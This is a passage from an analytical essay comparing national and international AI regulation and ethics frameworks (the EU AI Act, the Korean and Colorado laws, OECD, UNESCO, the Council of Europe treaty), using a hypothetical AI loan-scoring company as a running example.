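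Japan and South Korea are both democracies that want to promote AI and protect the public. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties for companies, while Korea's sets duties for high-impact systems and fines for breaching some of those duties.

Laws can also change much faster than a society's morals. In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That law never took effect. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, removed the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Coloradans are unlikely to have stopped caring about discrimination in those two years, and lenders there must still obey the state's ordinary discrimination law.

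Business opposition is a better explanation of the repeal. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, industry critics had complained from the start that the first law was too broad, burdened companies and left them unsure how to comply, and the new law tries to address these complaints. According to the law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the governor was probably also responding to federal pressure, including a new task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The two explanations are hard to separate because lobbyists and federal officials were asking for much the same thing. CBS News reported that the replacement bill also had broad bipartisan support, so some legislators may simply have thought the first law was badly written.

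The federal change on disparate impact is harder to classify. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the change carried out presidential orders and that the agency justified it by reading the words "on the basis of" to exclude the effects of a decision. Part of the difference from Europe therefore comes from how the laws were drafted. Congress wrote the credit statute in the 1970s without mentioning unintended effects, while EU directives written since 2000 explicitly define indirect discrimination.

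Yet whether fairness covers outcomes or only treatment is a moral question, and Americans disagree about it. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the change, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* condemned the result. Commenters are not a representative sample, so the comments do not show what most Americans think. But they do show that American law can adopt one side's definition of fairness while many Americans hold the other, so it would be misleading for a comparison to treat the rule as "the American view".

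### Industry, drafting and security

South Korea's law shows the influence of industrial strategy. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the country's science ministry wanted the grace period on fines to have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article also says that the government renamed the law's central oversight body the National AI Strategy Committee, and argues that this moved the body's focus from oversight to growth. A government can value privacy and fairness and still delay penalties because it fears that its companies will fall behind. The delay is partly a choice between values, since growth matters to people too, but it doesn't require an unusual moral view of lending.

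The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly for practical reasons. Businesses worried about meeting the August 2026 deadline without technical standards and guidelines, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. A lender cannot easily prove its data is good enough if nobody has published a test for it. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Europeans care less about unfair loan refusals.

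Some differences between AI laws are accidents of drafting. Korea's AI law applies to businesses that "provide" AI. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a lender which built its own scoring system could argue that it provides only loans and merely uses the AI internally, and conclude that it need not tell applicants about the system (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang was asking the government to close this gap and did not claim that the argument would succeed. Colorado's law avoids the problem. A lender that builds a system for its own use is not a "developer" under that law, but it is still a "deployer" and must notify applicants. This difference does not show that Coloradans care more than Koreans about being honest with borrowers.

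Security rivalry probably matters more for other kinds of AI than for credit scoring. Governments have a reason to want early access to the most capable models because they worry that these could help with cyberattacks or give a rival a military advantage. A credit score poses no such danger, but rivalry can still affect the company's data, since a government that distrusts foreign powers may not want them to hold its citizens' financial records. China requires credit agencies to store and process information collected in China within the country.

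### Differences that do express values

The clearest moral and political differences concern speech and the power of the state. China requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" in what their systems produce. The United States could hardly adopt an equivalent rule, because its constitution protects people from government control of their speech. Neither better-drafted laws nor an end to competition over AI would remove this disagreement.

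Chinese courts publish lists of people who have failed to obey judgments, including orders to repay debts, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context. These rules reflect different ideas of how widely the consequences of someone's conduct should spread, although they do not directly contradict each other, since a court order is not an AI score.

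A law is only indirect evidence of what a society believes. Chinese citizens did not choose their legislators in competitive elections, and many may disagree with the rules on speech. Laws in democracies can also differ from public opinion, because voters rarely choose a party for its position on credit scoring.

The values that matter most for the loan system are narrower, namely privacy and preventing discrimination. Europe gives people more extensive legal claims over their data than American federal law does, which probably reflects a real difference in priorities as well as a different legal history. But these priorities can change. Europe's 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, giving checks for discrimination more weight against privacy than before. Europe and the United States both want to prevent discrimination, but Europe does this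 partly by measuring it, while American rules rely mostly on stopping lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions for mortgages and some self-testing.

### What different laws mean for a common framework

Law gives a vague principle a definite meaning, but only where that law applies. The company might therefore support transparency everywhere and still send different letters in each country to people it refuses a loan.

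The company could also write one letter that contains everything any of these laws requires. Disclosure duties can usually be combined this way, so following the strictest rule everywhere is possible, if expensive. That approach does not always work for duties about discrimination. A European lender might record applicants' ethnicity to test the system, where the law allows it, but an American lender that asked for the same information on an ordinary personal loan could break the law. A company operating in both places would need two forms or would have to give up the test.

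Whether a firm makes one global product or several local ones depends largely on cost. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European standards through markets the "Brussels effect". She says this happens when the EU's market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than others, and companies find it cheaper to make one product than several. The loan company can cheaply change its letters for each country, but retraining the model on different data is expensive, so European rules on data quality would be more likely than rules on letters to affect the product it sells in Zambia.

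A strict European rule does not guarantee stricter treatment elsewhere. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft promised to extend the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them largely outside the regulation's scope.

There is much less evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for credit scoring do not yet apply. Radanliev reports, from interviews and compliance reports, that the Act's transparency requirements influenced the design of a cancer diagnosis system in Europe. The Act's high-risk duties were not in force when that paper appeared in 2025, though companies sometimes prepare early. A change made in Europe also would not show that the company made the same change elsewhere. The Act binds foreign companies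 that sell AI in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes, but this is the EU regulating its own market.

Legislators have borrowed from each other more visibly. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following the EU and Colorado acts in regulating AI by risk. An analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU finds that the Korean law has articles similar to those in the EU's Act and a Canadian bill. Similar wording does not always mean one country copied another. Korea's definition of an AI system closely resembles the EU's, but both also resemble the OECD's.

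Borrowed rules can also be much weaker than the originals, or fail to last. The largest fine under Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Colorado abandoned the approach before trying it. The GDPR's influence in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria has lasted longer, perhaps because it has been in force for years and other governments could see how it worked.

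European influence does not always make rules stricter. In August 2026, Korea's financial regulator held a meeting on reforming consent to the use of credit data. Do Su-hwa (2026) reports in *AI가 대신 금리인하 요구하고 대환대출까지⋯‘금융비서’ 나온다* that participants discussed the EU's "Digital Omnibus", the package that delayed the high-risk rules, as an example of deregulation abroad. People from the financial industry also asked at the meeting for looser consent rules in Korea.

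## Does AI change too fast for an agreed framework to keep up?

The EU's duties for credit scoring will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. AI will have changed a great deal in that time. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of rules. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some rules become obsolete and some new problems have no meaningful oversight.

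Law had trouble keeping up with science before AI. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals, when such substances seemed rare. Scientists later found that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the rule until 1996. Slow legal change also has advantages, because lenders can plan around stable rules and legislators have time to learn what a technology does before they regulate it.

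### Too early or too late

Passing laws faster would not solve the whole problem, because legislators might not know what to regulate. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While people can still easily control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

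When a lender first adopts the loan system, nobody may know whether scoring people on their airtime top-ups disadvantages an ethnic minority. Ten years later the answer may be clear, but by then the lender may have closed its branches and dismissed its loan officers.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A lender could follow this advice by keeping its old scoring method and some of its loan officers for a few years. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it.

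Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews what has happened since and concludes that the dilemma is real but less severe than its strongest versions suggest. Rich democracies have controlled many risks from new technologies because the harm arose in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still emits known pollutants. Risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

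That review mostly concerns environmental and safety risks, but the distinction is useful for AI. Credit scoring is closer to the familiar kind, since lenders discriminated and invaded people's privacy long before they used AI. AI models that can do many tasks are closer to the difficult kind.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The first public hint of the AI Act came in 2019, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and the European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose, such as scoring loan applicants. This sorting works poorly for a model that can translate, answer questions and write code, because it has no single purpose.

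In a November 2021 draft of the AI Act, EU governments, which negotiate laws through the Council, excluded general-purpose AI unless someone used it in a high-risk application (Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Six months later, the next draft reversed this and imposed some requirements on general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022).

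*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. But the draft of May 2022 shows that some officials had already noticed the gap. ChatGPT probably made the issue more urgent and the rules more extensive. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate requirements for foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models.

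The table compares the Act with a piece of soft law, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

| Date | Stage of the text | What AI systems could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | experts start drafting UNESCO's recommendation | language models write short passages but often lose the thread |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs, mostly for software developers who pay for access |
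| November 2021 | UNESCO's members adopt the recommendation; Council draft of the Act leaves out general-purpose AI | models also suggest lines of computer code |
| May 2022 | Council draft brings general-purpose AI in | models make detailed pictures from a written description |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position, six days after ChatGPT's release | anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot for an essay or a program |
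| July 2024 | EU publishes the Act | chatbots hold spoken conversations and interpret images |
| July 2026 | EU amends the Act and postpones the duties for credit scoring | chatbots can edit photos of real people on request |

UNESCO's recommendation took about a year and a half, while the EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. Non-binding agreements can therefore be faster, but UNESCO still finished a year before the release of ChatGPT, which changed how many people thought of AI.

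Recent progress has been faster still. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can figure out unfamiliar, game-like environments for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). During those eight months, the EU agreed and adopted one set of amendments to its AI Act.

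An ethical framework falls behind when AI starts to do something that its drafters did not consider. A rise in test scores alone does not make it obsolete. The loan system could become far more accurate, and the question of whether it may read call records would be the same.

### What the early principles left out

The organisations that wrote principles in 2018 and 2019 mostly had in mind systems that perform one task, often a decision about a person. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that technical definitions of AI models were also tied to particular tasks until the idea of a foundation model appeared in 2021. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after people were using it widely.

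One of the new uses is the AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or partner. None of the eleven headings in the 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues is about emotional attachment to a machine. The headings on autonomy and avoiding harm are relevant but leave the main questions open. For example, a lonely user may freely choose to spend six hours a day with a companion whose maker earns more the longer she stays. Anyone drafting a framework would have to decide whether such a product respects her autonomy or exploits her.

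Another example is the AI agent that acts on a user's behalf. In South Korea, Do Su-hwa has reported on plans for AI "financial secretaries" that would ask lenders for lower interest rates and refinance loans for their customers. A market trader's agent might apply to a loan company overnight and agree to share her call records. Most early principles on consent assume that a person reads a request and answers it. They do not settle whether an agent can consent for her, or whether it may favour lenders that pay its maker a commission. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* addresses the second question by proposing a duty of loyalty, but it appeared only in 2026.

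Some drafters did look ahead. *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019 by the engineering association IEEE, has a chapter on machines that recognise or imitate emotions. So if a survey has no heading for AI companions, the subject was not prominent enough to get one, but some drafters may still have anticipated it.

### Do broad principles age?

Good principles are general enough to stay largely relevant as AI changes. Fairness and privacy matter as much in 2026 as they did in 2018, and they apply to AI companions and agents too. The conflict between measures of fairness that Chouldechova described in 2017, for example, is the same for newer systems.

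But principles last partly because they leave much undecided. "AI should respect autonomy" will never be obsolete, yet it does not tell the maker of an AI companion what to do. Adding loyalty to the list would give the designer of an AI agent more guidance, although the duty to do good arguably already implied it. It is hard to find a principle in the early lists that changes in AI have made wrong, though the lists may have been incomplete.

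Specifications go out of date much faster than the aims behind them. The AI Act's original aim of protecting people's safety and rights still made sense after ChatGPT, but sorting AI systems by intended purpose no longer covered all the important systems. Rules for human control have a similar problem. For a loan decision, a regulator can give people the right to have a person review a refusal. If an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour, requiring someone to approve each step would make it useless, so the regulator would need another way to keep the user in charge.

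Institutions can fail even when the text is up to date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says the high-risk duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. AI's progress may have made the standards harder to write, but the regulation does not say so. So for the loan company, the delay is mostly an example of slow administration.

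A framework could therefore keep its principles for decades if someone had the authority and staff to keep revising its specifications. In a universal framework, societies would have to agree on each revision as well as the original text, unless they gave that authority to a common body.

### When an incident speeds up agreement

Rules can also change quickly after a visible scandal. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Users produced and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). EU negotiators were already working on amendments to the AI Act, and they added a ban on AI that creates sexual deepfakes before reaching agreement on 7 May 2026 (Koever, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte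 Pflichten für die Industrie*). The ban took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the scandal became widely known.

The timing suggests that the scandal contributed to the ban, although the regulation does not mention Grok. It also helped that the EU already had criminal law on child sexual abuse images, so nobody needed to be persuaded that they were wrong, and that a bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation. Parliament passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament press release, reports a single vote on the whole package, so the result does not show how many members supported the ban itself.

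Even with such wide agreement, the drafters had to decide many details. The ban covers systems made to produce these images. It also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. For images of adults, it applies only to realistic depictions of an identifiable person who has not consented, which excludes cartoons.

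Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She thinks the EU's law on online platforms should have helped prevent the scandal. If she is right, the scandal led to a new rule when the weaker point was the institution responsible for enforcing existing ones.

Incidents also draw attention to some harms more than others. A trader who is wrongly refused a loan usually cannot know that the system also refused a thousand people like her. The pattern appears only in statistics, which the lender may not collect. A framework that changed only after scandals would probably deal with shocking images long before unfair credit scores.

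### Ways to keep rules up to date

Legislators can try to write flexible rules from the start. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes the AI Act as an attempt at such "future-proof" regulation. The EU still had to amend it two years after publication, so flexible wording does not remove the need for revision.

A scheduled review gives legislators a regular chance to revise a law. The Act requires the EU to keep its list of banned practices under review, and the 2026 regulation cites this requirement when it adds the ban on sexual deepfakes. But a review can weaken a rule. In 1990, California required carmakers to sell some zero-emission cars from the 1998 model year and planned to review the rule every two years. The reviews let the state adjust to what manufacturers could build, but they also led to repeated delays and gave companies a reason to argue for the next postponement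 instead of preparing.

Legislators can also leave the details to technical bodies, which are supposed to update them more easily than a parliament can. The AI Act relies on two European standards organisations for this. A provider that follows their official standards benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows how slowly this has worked:

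- In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025.
- The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.
- The first standard, on how companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

The first standard took about 41 months, slightly longer than the Act took from proposal to publication. Leaving the details to technical committees does not guarantee speed, and it gives them some of the ethical choices. For example, a standard on testing for bias could favour one measure of fairness over another without a vote in any parliament.

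The EU responded by postponing the deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only bought itself time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and on that view, having the standards ready on time would not have been enough.

A rule can also expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators a broad power to demand business records until the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times, and intelligence agencies used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which a leak revealed in 2013. The power was due to expire again in 2015, so Congress had to make a decision, and it ended the bulk collection. The expiry date was useful once the public knew about the collection, but before then Congress had renewed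 the power almost routinely.

Expiry dates suit rules that permit a use of AI better than rules that protect people from one. If a country's permission for lenders to credit-score people from their text messages expires, lenders have to make the case for it again. If a ban on the practice expires, its supporters have to win a new vote, and lenders benefit from any deadlock. Deadlock is more likely when many countries must agree.

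Some lawyers would rely less on legislation and more on soft law, such as guidelines. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, concedes that soft law is far from perfect but thinks it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Organisations can revise a guideline faster than a parliament can change a law, and they can adopt it across borders. But a company can also ignore a guideline, because it is not legally binding.

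## What has been agreed internationally, and could less than a universal framework be enough?

Governments' international agreements on AI ethics are mostly soft law. The most widely accepted text is voluntary, and the one binding treaty is not yet in force. Several philosophers and lawyers have described weaker kinds of agreement that might serve some of the purposes of a universal framework. AI companies also now write their own rules, which apply in many countries at once.

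### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, about eight months after its expert group first met. The Recommendation contains five principles that are not legally binding: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability.

All OECD members and some other countries have accepted the OECD AI Principles. Spokes.wiki's *OECD AI Principles*, an unofficial reference page, gave the total as 47 adherents in June 2026, including the EU, Brazil and Singapore. According to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, which works to put the principles into practice, had 46 member countries by February 2026, including India, Senegal and Saudi Arabia. China and Russia have not adhered, but both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles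 drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. Countries outside the OECD have to choose to adhere, so a country's absence does not show that it objects to the content.

The evidence that the principles changed anything is mixed. By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions that follow the principles, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. But a government can follow a principle it would have adopted anyway. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that countries were implementing the recommendation and found it useful, but an organisation is likely to judge its own work favourably.

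The definition of an AI system is better evidence of the OECD's influence. The OECD revised its definition in 2023, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty repeats it almost word for word, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". South Korea's definition is also very similar. The OECD has therefore probably had more effect on which systems the rules cover than on what the rules require.

The principles are easy for the loan company to accept. Under them, it should give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the result. But it is expected to give a plain account of the data and factors behind a decision only "where feasible and useful", and it could argue that explaining a complex model is neither.

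### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 193 members at the time adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. UNESCO (2020) reported that a consultation on it in the summer of 2020 drew more than 800 online responses, involved about 1,000 people in meetings and workshops, and produced over 50,000 comments. Nearly half of the member governments, however, did not help to negotiate the text they adopted. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), only 48 sent written comments, and 102 took part in the negotiations of April and June 2021.

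The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and attended the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026 (Axios, *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes*, 2025).

*Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) lists the American government's stated reasons for withdrawing from UNESCO: its admission of Palestine in 2011, its support for "divisive social and cultural causes", and its focus on the UN's development goals. None of these reasons is about AI, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the United States rejects the principles in UNESCO's AI recommendation. The withdrawal will also make little legal difference, because the recommendation was never binding.

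According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, to assess how ready they were to apply its recommendation. These assessments show that governments took an interest, but not that any AI system treats people better as a result. There is also evidence of governments ignoring the recommendation. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that it opposes mass surveillance, yet some of the countries that adopted it were known to use AI for that purpose.

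### How 193 countries agreed on one text

One aim of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is "to provide a universal framework of values, principles and actions". The wording shows how so many governments with different values could accept it.

Much of what has been agreed internationally is broad. AI should work "for the good of humanity", and companies and others involved in AI should "promote social justice and safeguard fairness". A government can sign this whether it thinks fairness means treating every loan applicant by the same rule or achieving equal results for different groups. AI should also improve people's quality of life, but people and communities may decide for themselves what that means, provided that nobody's rights or dignity suffer.

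The text also leaves governments wide discretion. They are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through measures that fit "the constitutional practice and governing structures of each State". In the chapter on policy, UNESCO (2021) adds that AI policymaking should take into account "the circumstances and priorities of each Member State", so a government that does very little can say that it has other priorities.

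Where principles conflict, the recommendation mostly leaves the choice to whoever faces it. It says that "there may be tensions between these values and principles" and that "a contextual assessment will be necessary". It does require any restriction of a human right to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. But two regulators could both follow the recommendation, apply this test to a market trader's call records, and still disagree about whether wider access to credit justifies the intrusion.

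Some of the agreement is specific. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. A lender that applied this to loans would need a real appeals process that ends with a person reviewing the decision. Governments may have found such a specific demand easier to accept because they were free not to carry it out.

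The recommendation has therefore been very widely accepted without shared meanings or a common way to resolve conflicts. Its text describes it as a universal framework, but it would need both to be one in the full sense.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel, Uruguay and the EU. The Council of Europe says all members of the G7 group of rich democracies have signed, but France, Germany and Italy have done so only through the EU.

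A country that has signed the treaty must also ratify it before being bound to carry it out. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states, followed by a wait of more than three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after the October list, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. Some websites wrongly describe it as already in force.

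No African country has signed the treaty, and neither have China and India. This does not mean they all refused, because most countries outside Europe cannot join until the treaty takes effect unless they took part in negotiating it. But some governments would probably stay out even if they could join, because the treaty is about protecting democracy as well as human rights.

The treaty is binding but gives governments a lot of freedom. Each country must apply the principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system" (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They must apply it to their own public authorities, but for private companies they can choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles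 and Ukraine other measures, so the loan company could face different duties in two countries under the same treaty. The EU will implement the treaty through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so the treaty probably adds little to what the company must do there.

The treaty's rule on equality is just as flexible. Countries must make sure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination, "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". The EU and the United States have both signed the treaty, although they now disagree about unintended discrimination, as in the SIM card example. Since the rule largely relies on the law that already applies to each of them, it is not clear that either would have to change its position.

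The treaty would still help some people, because it requires a country to make sure that people affected by an AI decision get enough information to contest it and can complain to an authority. But these remedies are for human rights violations. A trader refused a loan because of her ethnicity would probably have a claim, while one refused because the system misread her phone records might not.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

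The UN's recent work on AI has produced forums for discussion rather than rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can bind a government. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise evidence about AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to compare their approaches. The General Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

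The United States opposed even this panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and American officials had already rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. They objected to the UN having this role, but did not claim to have different ethical principles from everyone else.

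Governments also sign declarations at the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

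A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration emphasised access to AI and economic benefits, and relied on voluntary cooperation. The same American administration had refused to sign in Paris, and its moral views are unlikely to have changed much in twelve months. A refusal to sign can depend on the wording, the host and the politics of the moment, so counting signatures is a poor way to measure moral disagreement. Signatures are equally poor evidence of agreement, because nobody enforces either declaration.

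### Agreeing for different reasons

John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus to explain how a democracy can be stable when its citizens hold different religions and philosophies. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons, so nobody has to give up their own beliefs or adopt anyone else's.

Rawls distinguished this kind of agreement from a truce. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants in parts of Europe tolerated each other because neither side could win. Either side would have had a reason to stop tolerating the other if it had become strong enough. Later, many of them came to believe, for reasons within their own faith, that persecution was wrong, so toleration no longer depended on who was stronger. An agreement on AI that states keep only because it suits them would be a truce in this sense, like the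 rules based on self-interest that Coeckelbergh considers.

Gabriel applied the idea to AI in 2020. He suggests looking for principles that people with different moral theories could each endorse, instead of asking which theory is true and building it into AI. He considers human rights a promising place to start. This goes further than Rawls, who was writing mainly about people who share a country and its institutions. For relations between peoples, Rawls expected agreement on a much shorter list of rights.

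People can agree on a rule without accepting each other's reasons for it. One example is a rule that lenders must not read applicants' text messages in secret. A liberal could support it because secret reading takes away the applicant's control over her own life. Someone who follows ubuntu could support it because secret reading damages the applicant's relationships with the people who wrote to her. A Confucian could say that secret reading undermines trust within the family, and an economist could say that it will make people stop using their phones freely.

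The difficulty comes when the lender asks the applicant for permission to read her messages. The liberal may be satisfied because the applicant has made her own choice, but the ubuntu thinker may not be, because the messages are also her cousins'. Their different reasons for supporting the rule did not matter while everyone agreed on it, but they matter once someone has to interpret it. Supporters of overlapping consensus can answer that the rule against secret reading is still worth having, and that disputes about permission are now narrower. This is a fair answer, but it means the consensus covers only part of what the company needs to know.

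It is also hard to tell whether an overlapping consensus exists. A government may sign a principle because it believes in it, because signing requires nothing of it, or because a trading partner asked it to. Only in the first case would the agreement have the stability Rawls had in mind.

### Agreeing on the case and leaving out the theory

Rawls hoped that people who disagree about the deepest questions could agree on general principles of justice. Sunstein noticed that people often can't agree on general principles either, but can agree on what to do in a particular case or on a fairly specific rule. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. His main example was a court, where judges may reach the same verdict but would never finish if they first had to agree on a theory of justice.

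UNESCO's recommendation is largely an agreement on principles but not on what they require, the reverse of agreeing on a rule but not on the principles behind it. The two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse because both leave something open. Diplomats can sign a general principle, but a lender who has to decide what to do needs an agreed rule.

A rule for lenders might let a rejected applicant see the data about her and have mistakes corrected. The consumers' association could support this because it is fair to her, the data protection authority because the data is hers, and the lender because wrong data leads to bad loans. None of them needs to decide whether fairness matters more than privacy. Something similar has already happened in law, where both China and the EU give people a right to an explanation.

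Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in 2021. They were concerned about a split between people who work on the harms AI already causes and people who work on the long-term risks of much more advanced AI. They argued that the two groups could support the same policies without agreeing on which problem is more important, for example by working together to protect public debate from manipulation. Their argument shows that the approach makes sense for AI, but it isn't evidence that it would work between societies, because many of the experts and campaigners in these two groups share a similar education and culture.

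An agreement without a shared theory gives little help with new cases. If the parties agreed on the correction rule for three different reasons, they may disagree about whether it applies when a trader's AI agent submitted the application and chose which data to send. Sunstein answers that people can reason by analogy from settled cases, as courts do, and discuss deeper principles when they must. That works best where the same people meet regularly and record their decisions, which international negotiators often don't do.

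A more troubling objection is that everyone may agree on something unjust. Lenders in many countries once expected a married woman to get her husband's signature, and a committee of bankers and officials could have agreed on this for several different reasons. Leaving out theory would have protected the practice from criticism. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes need to challenge a settled practice by appealing to a general principle. An incompletely theorised agreement is therefore safer if the people it affects are among those who have to agree.

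### A short list of prohibitions

Governments might find it easier to agree on which uses of AI to ban than on what good AI looks like. People with different ideas of a good life often fear the same things, and they can agree on a ban without ranking their principles.

The existing texts show less agreement on what to ban than one might expect. UNESCO's recommendation opposes using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", but the paragraph that says this doesn't define either term. If the loan company lowered an applicant's score because her friends on social media had missed payments, some people would call it social scoring and others ordinary credit assessment. The Council of Europe's treaty has no common list of bans. Each country must consider whether it needs a ban on uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Although the treaty's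 negotiators mostly came from democracies, they left this decision to each government.

In lending, a short list could forbid companies from publishing debtors' names, threatening their relatives, or refusing people loans because of their race. Most of the regulators, lenders and borrowers' groups in the example would probably accept all three bans. The list would protect people from some of the worst conduct of digital lenders.

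A minimal list would not settle whether the company may use call records or which measure of fairness it should meet, so most disputes about the system would remain. Its supporters would reply that it was never meant to resolve those disputes, and that countries shouldn't have to wait for a complete theory of fair lending before they stop lenders from threatening people's mothers. Countries can also add to the list later. But a company that obeys the list may claim to be ethical, as if the list covered everything that matters.

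### Agreeing on how to decide

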